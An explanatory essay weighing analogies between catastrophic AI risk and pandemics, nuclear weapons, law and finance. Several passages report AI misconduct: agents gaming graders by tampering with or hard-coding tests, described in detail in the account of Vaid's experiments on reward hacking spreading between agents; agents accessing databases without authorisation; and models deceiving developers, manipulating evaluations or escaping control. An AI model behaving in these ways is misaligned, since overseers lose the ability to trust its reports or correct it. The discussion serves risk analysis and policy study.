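# Analogies for catastrophic AI risk: pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change, finance and other precedents

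## What the comparisons claim and how to test one

People who try to judge the danger of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to dangers they already know, such as pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change and financial crises. The *Statement on AI Risk*, a signed one-sentence statement released by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, on 30 May 2023, is the best-known example. It says that mitigating the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such ...".

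The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of three companies that build the most capable systems: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Specialists in the older dangers also signed, including Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist who studies famine after nuclear war. Meta's leaders had not signed when the Center for AI Safety published its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

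Signatories only had to agree that the risk of extinction from AI deserves the same sort of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. They did not have to agree on how probable extinction is, what would cause it or what governments should do, or believe that AI spreads like a virus or deters attack like a nuclear weapon. Two threats can deserve equal priority for quite different reasons. If a threat's weight is roughly its probability times the number of deaths, counting only people now alive, then the certain death of 8 million people weighs the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing all 8 billion.

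The organisers' preamble says they wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to let experts see how many others shared it. Their press release went further. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", but signing the sentence does not commit anyone to that comparison of size. In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, argued that the world had cooperated successfully to reduce nuclear risk and that AI needs the same level of effort. He may well be right, but he was drawing a policy conclusion from history, which the other signatories did not endorse by signing.

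Much of the worry behind the sentence concerns misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Developers train a large model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and a model can score well while learning an aim that differs from the intended one. If developers reward a model for code that passes tests, for instance, it may learn to tamper with the tests. Misuse, in which a person has the bad intention, is a separate problem. How much harm a misaligned system can do depends on what it can do unsupervised. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that by late 2026 AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, could find and exploit unknown flaws in software and had got into outside databases without authorisation. The extreme case is loss of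 control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that act against their interests.

### How big a catastrophe

Two people who both expect AI to cause a "catastrophe" may be thinking of events that differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred million.

Legal definitions are at the small end of the scale. In September 2025 California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which covers developers of frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological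 or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislators first set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, then changed it to California's figure in March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Illinois has since adopted a virtually identical definition (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), and both states' laws take effect in January 2027. One airliner crash would be large enough to meet the casualty threshold. That seems low for "catastrophic", but it suits laws that mostly require companies to assess and disclose risks. New York dropped an earlier ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

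The definition requires a single incident, so a gradual transfer of power to AI systems without any one disaster would not obviously count. SB 53 partly fills this gap by separately requiring developers to report a model that deceives them in order to subvert their controls, even if nobody has died. This duty applies when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

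Covid-19's death toll was several hundred thousand times the legal threshold. The World Health Organization's *World Health Statistics 2026* estimates that 22.1 million more people died in 2020–2023 than earlier trends would predict. Countries reported only 7.0 million Covid-19 deaths; the difference comes from under-reporting and indirect effects such as disrupted health care. Even the higher figure is less than 0.3% of the world's population, and the yearly excess fell from 10.4 million in 2021 to 3.3 million in 2023.

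The evidence for nuclear war's global effects comes only from models. These combine simulations of climate, crops and fisheries. In them, smoke from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, blocks sunlight and cools the planet for about a decade. In the smallest scenario, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each, the blasts kill 27 million people, and 255 million are without food by the end of the second year. In the largest, a war between the United States, its allies and Russia with 4,400 weapons, 360 million people die directly and about 5.3 billion are left without food, out of a modelled population of 6.7 billion. These famine figures assume that international food trade stops, and they depend heavily on what survivors do. One India–Pakistan scenario leaves 2.5 billion people without food, but the same harvests could feed everyone if people ate all the grain now grown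 for livestock, wasted nothing at home and shared food evenly across the world.

Even the largest of these wars leaves roughly a billion people alive. Extinction would kill more than eight billion and prevent any later generations.

This section uses three terms to describe the severity of harm. Bounded harm is damage, however serious, that ends and from which humanity can recover. A global catastrophe kills or gravely harms people worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An incident just above the threshold in SB 53 would be bounded harm but far from a global catastrophe, while Covid-19 was both bounded harm and a global catastrophe. A large nuclear war would certainly be a global catastrophe, but it would be bounded only if the survivors could rebuild, which we can't determine from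 a model of food supply.

Death counts alone are not enough to rank events by severity. A permanent loss of control could in principle kill few people and still be existential. So a comparison with Covid-19 or nuclear war may give good reason to expect millions or billions of deaths but no reason to expect the catastrophe to be permanent.

### How an argument from analogy works

Inferring something about AI from pandemics or nuclear weapons is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the basic form of such arguments. A familiar case, called the source, shares certain features with the case in question, called the target. The source has some further feature, and the arguer concludes that the target plausibly has it too.

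The philosopher Mary Hesse drew this as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Each row shows a similarity or difference between the two, and each column shows how the features of one case are connected, such as what causes what. Most people who argue about analogies argue about the rows. One side lists similarities, the other lists differences, and the longer list is taken to win. This is a poor method because a real similarity can count against the conclusion. For example, one could argue that Mars may have microbes because it is frozen, like the Antarctic lakes where microbes live. But cold hinders life. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which made it less like Antarctica but a better place for microbes.

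Hesse required an analogy to have observable similarities, a causal relation in the source between the shared features and the inferred one, and no known essential differences. Each requirement turned out to be a little too strict. Mathematicians argue well from analogies that involve nothing observable. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell, and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause linking those properties to attraction by pointed metal, but the guess was sensible, and he added, "Let the experiment be made." And nobody can say which differences are essential before knowing what the analogy is meant to prove.

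Paul Bartha, a more recent philosopher of science, therefore keeps two conditions. There must be a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the further feature being inferred. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. In arguments about disasters, the connection is nearly always causal. A disanalogy is then a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion, and other differences don't weaken the argument, however striking they are.

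An analogy from pharmacology passes the test. In 1934 Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, chemically similar to morphine, as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann conjectured that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects. The connection in the source, morphine, is reasonable because a drug's structure shapes its effects on the body, and he knew of nothing in meperidine that would break that connection. Tests on animals and then on people showed that meperidine was an effective painkiller.

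An analogy can support some conclusions and not others. In the old theory of heat, physicists successfully modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid, which is conserved, meaning that whatever leaves one place arrives in another. They later discovered that heat is not conserved. Hesse thought this defeated the analogy, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow. Under Bartha's version, any conclusion that rests on conservation fails, but the equations for the two kinds of flow still have the same form and remain usable.

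An analogy that passes the test may still prove very little. Bartha distinguishes two senses of "plausible", one meaning that a claim has some degree of probability and the other that it deserves to be taken seriously and investigated. Schaumann's analogy justified a trial of meperidine, and the trials supplied the remaining evidence. Researchers can't run a trial of human extinction. They can test links in the causal chain, such as whether models deceive their developers, but the final step from source to target has to rest on argument.

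### Four uses of a comparison

How strict the test should be depends on what the comparison is for. Some comparisons only explain. Someone who calls an AI model a "black box" conveys that its inner workings are hard to read but implies nothing about the future.

Other comparisons rank threats, as the 2023 statement does. A ranking requires some estimate of how likely and how large each threat is, but the threats don't have to share a mechanism.

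A comparison can't support a prediction without the causal connection. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, observes that societies absorbed the printing press, the Black Death, nuclear weapons, the internet and other upheavals, and expects AI to be governable in its ordinary effects but to carry extreme risks at the margin. Testing this prediction requires asking what made the earlier upheavals governable. Time is an obvious candidate, since Makrehchi notes that printing took decades to spread and to be governed, and that AI is spreading unusually fast. The list is also limited because it could not include an upheaval that humanity failed to survive.

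Comparisons are also used to recommend policies, which is the hardest use to justify. Makrehchi likens AI to nuclear technology "in terms of consequences rather than physics", because in both fields failures may be irreversible and the same knowledge has peaceful and hostile uses. He therefore recommends outside audits, incident reports, export controls and tracking of compute, the chips and processing power that train and run AI models. But nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex facilities, whereas an AI model spreads easily once somebody releases its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Makrehchi acknowledges this difference and concludes that treaties modelled on arms control may be too slow. The similar consequences are a reason for urgency, but they do not by themselves justify any particular remedy, because a remedy that works in one field carries over to another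 only if the conditions it depends on are present there too.

### Maas's catalogue and the law

Pandemics and nuclear weapons are a small share of the comparisons people make with AI. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveys 55 analogies and sorts them into five groups: what AI is (a brain, an alien, a trick), how it works (an agent, a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a successor), what it is for (a weapon, an adviser, the new electricity) and what side effects it has (a pollutant, a driver of existential risk). Nuclear weapons fall in the group about uses, as a model for AI as a "critical strategic asset".

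A comparison used to make predictions can be wrong, as the theory that heat is a fluid was. Maas holds that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, but this is fair only for comparisons used to explain.

Maas argues that the choice of analogy matters at five stages: which technologies people develop, how scholars study their effects, which problems reach the political agenda, how policymakers frame the options, and how legislators and courts respond. In the 1950s, Soviet ideologues rejected the likeness between man and machine, and Soviet researchers came to treat computers as aids to human thought, while American programmes tried to build machines that could think. Early debates about nanotechnology drew heavily on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified crops. Proposals to model an international AI body on the International Atomic Energy Agency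 or the physics laboratory CERN carry assumptions about which problems need a global answer and whether one is feasible. The influence of metaphors is limited, since in at least one experiment changing the metaphor shifted opinion without overturning the majority.

Courts are especially exposed to misleading analogies, because judges in common-law countries reason from precedent and stretching an old rule is easier than negotiating a new one. At their best, they apply something close to Bartha's test. In 1932 the House of Lords found a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it, partly because she had no chance to inspect the contents. Later judges extended the rule to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. They refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, since he had been able to examine the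 crane and knew of its faults. The judges compared the cases by whether the victim could have checked for the defect, even though ginger beer and lifts have little else in common.

Judges do not yet have an agreed feature of that sort for AI. Artists who sued the makers of image generators described the programs as collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Others compare the programs to an art inspector who takes measurements, which would make training a model lawful or put it outside copyright altogether. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives another example involving Section 230, a 1996 American law that shields web platforms from liability for third-party content. A chatbot's maker is probably immune if courts liken the chatbot to a search engine, but can be liable for what it writes if they liken it to an author.

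The comparison with consumer products bears most directly on misaligned AI. Maas argues that regulators who treat AI as a product will look for harm to customers and may overlook risks that arise during development. A misaligned model could cause harm inside the company that trained it, before it has any customers. Cooley notes that California, and later New York, addressed this risk by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months.

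## Pandemics: fast spread and early action

A new virus can reach most of the world within months of infecting its first person, and a government that responds late faces a far larger outbreak. People who liken AI to a pandemic may be thinking of this speed. They may also mean that bad behaviour could pass from one AI system to another like an infection, or that developers should copy the way laboratories handle dangerous microbes. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

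### Growth and the value of acting early

Epidemiologists measure spread by the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. While R stays constant, one case leads to an average of Rⁿ new cases in the nth generation of infections. With an R of 2.5, that means 2.5 new cases in the first generation, 6.25 in the second and about 244 in the sixth. If R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

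Suppose a government has measures that would cut R from 2.5 to 0.8. Each current case then leads to 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … further cases, which adds up to 4. If the measures begin with the third generation, when about 16 people are newly infected, about 60 more people will catch the disease. If they begin with the sixth, nearly 1,000 more will. For a disease like Covid-19, three generations take about two weeks, and that delay makes the rest of the outbreak about 16 times larger.

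David Manheim, in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, rejects most comparisons between AI and disease but accepts that AI progress is exponential and that Covid-19 showed the need to intervene early. Even this comparison is imperfect, because harm in an epidemic grows with the number of cases. If 1% of infected people die, ten times as many cases means roughly ten times as many deaths. An AI model's harm has no such fixed ratio to its capability, since it also depends on the model's goals, who uses it and what safeguards surround it. Some new capabilities even reduce harm, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do.

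Anthropic's models of July 2026 are an example. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined them with access to the company's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from these models was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

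AI progress doesn't have to keep to a fixed rate either. In an epidemic, R usually falls as people recover and become immune. With a starting R of 2.5 and lasting immunity, the outbreak stops growing once 60% of people are immune. AI research may speed up instead, because better models help to build their successors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Readers also can't check much of the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment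 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Doubling the pace of exponential growth squares the improvement made in a year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a worked example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year. At double the pace, they improve 81-fold. If the acceleration itself compounds, growth is faster than any fixed exponential. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that what she calls a naive extrapolation of this compounding leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. A shortage of chips or of good experiments could slow the trend, as immunity slows the spread of a virus.

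The problem of late information carries over well from epidemics to AI. Health officials count cases days after the infections happened, so the true outbreak is larger than the reported one. AI developers measure progress with tests on finished models, long after the research that produced them. In Anthropic's example, information that is six months old understates the current position threefold at the normal pace and ninefold at double that pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found that Anthropic had admitted to investors that it had previously recognised an acceleration only after it occurred. On 10 November 2026 the company told them that it now considered its threshold for dramatic acceleration met, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models rather than by what it had observed in current ones. This is early action in the epidemiologist's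 sense, with the usual risk that the forecast is wrong.

It is harder to say what to do early. Somebody who stays at home during an epidemic reduces transmission whatever the neighbours do. Anthropic argues, however, that a careful AI developer who pauses alone might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong. It has still accepted some restraint. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Such a pause limits how many people can use a new model but does little about a misaligned model already at work inside the company.

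### Contagion between AI agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid (2026) tested whether AI agents pick up reward hacking from one another. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each working session of a model counted as one agent, and was counted again in each round. The sessions used only six commercial models, and about four-fifths used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

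Each agent received a programming problem with several visible tests, one of which required a wrong answer. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Honest agents either submitted correct code, which failed the faulty test, or reported the fault, while cheating agents wrote code that returned the wrong answer. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed.

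When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced further cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

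Much of this looks like an infection. Exposure came first, and more exposure had a larger effect. In one experiment, 44% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheats, 96% when it contained one, and all of them when it contained three. Some models were more susceptible than others. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials, although Vaid notes that in another team's experiments an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival. Timing mattered too. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not yet label the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it did.

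But a third of the agents in the first team experiment cheated in the opening round, when the record was still empty and they could not have picked up cheating from one another. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Without it, and with an empty record, 4 of 68 team agents did. The early cheating is therefore closer to food poisoning at a banquet, where guests fall ill from eating the same dish, than to a disease that spreads between people.

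The behaviour also depended mostly on the text that agents read. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, only slightly above that baseline. The models' weights never changed. Unlike a hospital treating a patient, a company can replace an affected agent with a fresh copy and clean its records, provided it knows which records to clean.

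The network results can't be used to estimate a reproduction number. The rise from 11% to 30% is a factor of about 1.4 per round, but the planted agent kept cheating throughout, and on the other problem used in the networks, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule. The harm was also slight, since agents only passed a test they should have failed. Vaid's experiments are good evidence that one accepted violation can become many in systems that share their work, but they don't show whether a more dangerous aim, such as resisting shutdown, would spread the same way.

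### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

Laboratories match their precautions to the organism. In the American system, Biosafety Level 1 covers microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and staff can work with them at an open bench. Level 4 covers agents such as the Ebola virus, and staff handle them in sealed cabinets or wear sealed suits with their own air supply. Anthropic loosely modelled the "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs) in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, on this scheme. More capable models would require stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

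In the first version, Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely blank, hoping to fill them in later. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 for relevant models, mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards included programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

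The higher levels never arrived. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy in February, it explained that fixed capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Some of the strictest safeguards also looked impossible for one company to build without help from governments.

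Biosafety levels work because a laboratory usually knows which organism it has, and doctors have already seen what that organism does to people. The organism's danger also changes little from year to year. An AI developer, however, has to discover what a new model can do, and the model's many abilities advance at different speeds. By March 2025, Anthropic had acknowledged part of this, observing that its thresholds did not fall naturally into discrete levels.

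Misalignment can make test results less reliable for AI than for viruses. Anthropic warns that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests, which a virus cannot do. A containment level based on manipulated results could be too low.

Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed version 3.4, in effect since July, as current on 2 December 2026. That version keeps the term ASL only for safeguards on existing models. For future capabilities, it replaces the list of required controls with a "strong argument" that the developer should make about the risk. The promise to delay development now applies mainly when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, or when it has strong evidence that they can all show their own highly capable models to be safe. The general practice of deciding in advance which abilities call for which precautions has lasted. OpenAI and Google DeepMind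 adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and GovAI regards such frameworks as a foundation for the frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### Covid-19 spending as a yardstick

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the pandemic to measure what people gave up to avoid dying. His argument does not require AI to resemble a virus. In the United States, Covid-19 carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and the fall in economic activity as people tried to avoid it cost nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP). Jones reasons that if AI might kill at least as large a share of the population, a comparable sacrifice could be worthwhile.

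His main calculation starts from the value that American agencies place on preventing one death when they write safety rules, about $10 million.

1. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person.
2. GDP per person is about $85,000 a year, so this is more than one year's entire output.
3. If the danger arrives once in the next 10 to 20 years, society can spread the cost, which gives roughly 5–10% of GDP a year.
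4. Spending removes only part of the risk, so the justified amount depends on how effective it is.

The fourth step needs a model, and Jones's baseline assumes a 1% chance of extinction, a ten-year wait before the danger arrives, and spending that can remove at most half of the risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. After adjusting for ageing and the delay, he values the remaining life of an average American at about 120 years of consumption. The willingness to pay is then 120 × 1% × 0.5, or 60% of a year's GDP. A rough formula subtracts 20 percentage points for imperfect effectiveness, which leaves 40% of GDP each year. That approximation fails for sums this large, and the exact solution is 15.8%.

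The answer moves a good deal when one assumption changes:

| Assumption changed in Jones's model | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% |
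| The danger is 20 years away, not 10 | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations that drew the uncertain numbers at random, with an extinction risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. An extinction risk of 0.1% is low enough to make the best amount zero if the other baseline values are unchanged.

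One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said that he could not give the right figure but that it was far above current spending (Gilson, 2026).

Covid-19 supports only part of this argument. During the pandemic, people gave up 4% of one year's GDP in response to a 0.3% risk. At the same ratio, a 1% risk would justify about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for a decade. That is close to Jones's cautious figure of 1% and far below his baseline. The rest of the baseline comes from the $10 million value placed on a life. Jones adds that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the optimal amount.

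The estimates of effectiveness are the weakest numbers, and the pandemic is no guide to them. People who stayed at home in 2020 could expect to lower their own risk at once, and officials could watch infections fall. But nobody knows how much a billion dollars of alignment research reduces the chance of extinction, so Jones tries nearly the whole range from useless to very effective. The model also puts a monetary value only on deaths, so it leaves out a permanent loss of control that most people survive.

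### Is the comparison unhelpful as a whole?

Manheim finds the differences between biological risk and AI risk more compelling than the similarities. He first argues that a pathogen attacks only its host's body, which barely changes, has evolved defences and is intensively researched, whereas AI could also do harm through computers, infrastructure, markets, courts or politics. Few of these systems evolved or were built to resist such an attack.

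Manheim also argues that countermeasures and standards are further developed for pandemics than for AI. Public health has partly effective defences against pandemics, a treaty bans biological weapons, and decades of work have made laboratory accidents rarer. Doctors and laboratories know which diseases to report and to whom. For AI, he found mostly theoretical remedies, perhaps a few thousand people working on them, and no settled rules on what developers must report or how they should build risky systems.

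One commenter objected that immunology is poorly understood, since no immunologist could say without trials whether a new vaccine would provoke an autoimmune reaction. Manheim answered that biologists at least have trusted, if expensive, ways to find out, whereas AI developers cannot verify that a system is safe without deploying it. This seems to be his best point. It concerns what a safety regime needs in order to work, and Anthropic's trouble with its safety levels supports it.

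Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the question in the title has no answer. He said that whether he and Manheim are more alike than different depends on the topic, since they are nearly identical for a discussion of cardiovascular physiology but probably not for one about films. He reasoned the same way about AI and pathogens. This is similar to Bartha's test, in which a difference counts only against the claims it undermines. Byrnes also doubted that anyone can explain AI without analogies, because listeners understand even a phrase like "computer chips" through other things that run on chips.

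Byrnes is right about the logic, and Manheim largely conceded it. He offered to soften the title to "Biorisk is Often an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk", and agreed that AI resembles biological weapons in that countries may pursue it without appreciating the danger if it escapes control. He still objected that, in his experience, people move from a careful claim to a sweeping one, such as that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens.

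Several of the gaps that Manheim listed have since narrowed. He wrote that no body existed to receive reports of AI incidents, but California's SB 53 has since given developers a state office to report to. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. China amended its Cybersecurity Law in 2025 to cover AI safety, according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China.

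His point about standards has held up better. The American laws mostly leave developers to write their own safety frameworks, and Amodei was still proposing legislation on testing, auditing and outside evaluators in November 2026. No treaty bans dangerous AI development the way the Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. A biosafety officer, by contrast, can look up the required precautions for most known pathogens in a manual.

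## The first atomic bomb and reactor safety: calculating the chance of disaster

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had no established procedures to follow, but they had a theory of the atomic nucleus, and in 1942 they used it to assess whether their bomb might destroy the world. Writers on AI often cite this episode to argue that anyone building something that could kill everyone should first calculate the probability of that outcome, and stop if it is too high. Similar calculations are routine in nuclear power, where the predictions can be compared with decades of accidents.

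### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Edward Teller asked a small meeting of physicists in Berkeley whether a fission bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The bomb would release energy by splitting heavy nuclei, and the heat might make nuclei of nitrogen, the main gas in air, fuse and release more energy. If that energy heated the next layer of air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who went on to lead the laboratory's theorists, did the calculations and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely". He recalled this in a 1991 interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

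Bethe had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so nobody could yet call ignition impossible, according to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. The best-known version of the argument is a secret report, LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the first test. It treats ignition as a matter of energy balance:

1. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the heated air loses it.
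2. The most dangerous reaction joins two nitrogen nuclei, which then break up into magnesium and helium and release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The report assumes that every fusion releases this full amount.
3. Nuclei repel each other, so most collisions come to nothing. In its most pessimistic case, the report assumes that two nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch.
4. The hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.
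5. Dividing the rate of loss by the rate of production gives a "safety factor". Ignition requires a factor below 1.

The ratio of energy lost to energy produced stays above 1 at every temperature. It is a thousand at 11 billion kelvins, whereas a real bomb briefly reaches tens of millions of kelvins, as Yiu (2020) explains in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The ratio falls as the air gets hotter, to only about two at 110 billion kelvins, but no bomb then planned could heat the air that much.

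The 1946 report's argument is strong because it overestimates the danger wherever a number was uncertain. Physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the reaction and found fusion less likely than the report had assumed. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times the largest ever exploded, even if the water held twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it does. Still, the 1946 report concluded that its argument was complex, lacked satisfactory experimental support and needed more work.

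### Compton's disputed limit

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. Horgan and some recent writers on AI give the figure as one in three million, which is a ninth of Buck's figure and looks like a copying error. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a chance of three in a million means nearly 7,000 expected deaths, while one in three million means fewer than 800.

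Bethe rejected any such figure, writing in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". LA-602 is consistent with his account, since it calculates a ratio of energies, not a probability. Bethe also said that Compton never saw his calculations. The story is therefore poor evidence that anyone in 1945 weighed a numerical risk of extinction and accepted it.

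But a probability does enter once somebody asks whether the argument itself could be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set this out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010):

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

When a calculated risk is tiny, most of the real risk comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose disaster is impossible if the argument is sound, so the first term is zero. If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and such a flaw would leave a one in 100 chance of ignition, the total risk is one in 100,000. That is more than three times Compton's supposed limit.

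### The reaction that Castle Bravo's designers missed

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, codenamed Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers expected only the lighter one, lithium-6, to contribute to the explosion, with the heavier lithium-7 practically inert. But fast neutrons split the lithium-7, producing tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an account from the same year, gives the expected yield as four to six megatons and the actual yield as about 14. The usual figure today is 15, roughly three times the prediction (FPRI, 2015). Fallout poisoned several hundred people, including Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

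In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord compares the two calculations, one of which the physicists got right and the other wrong. He concludes that this record was not good enough to stake humanity's future on, though he doesn't infer that the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been 50%.

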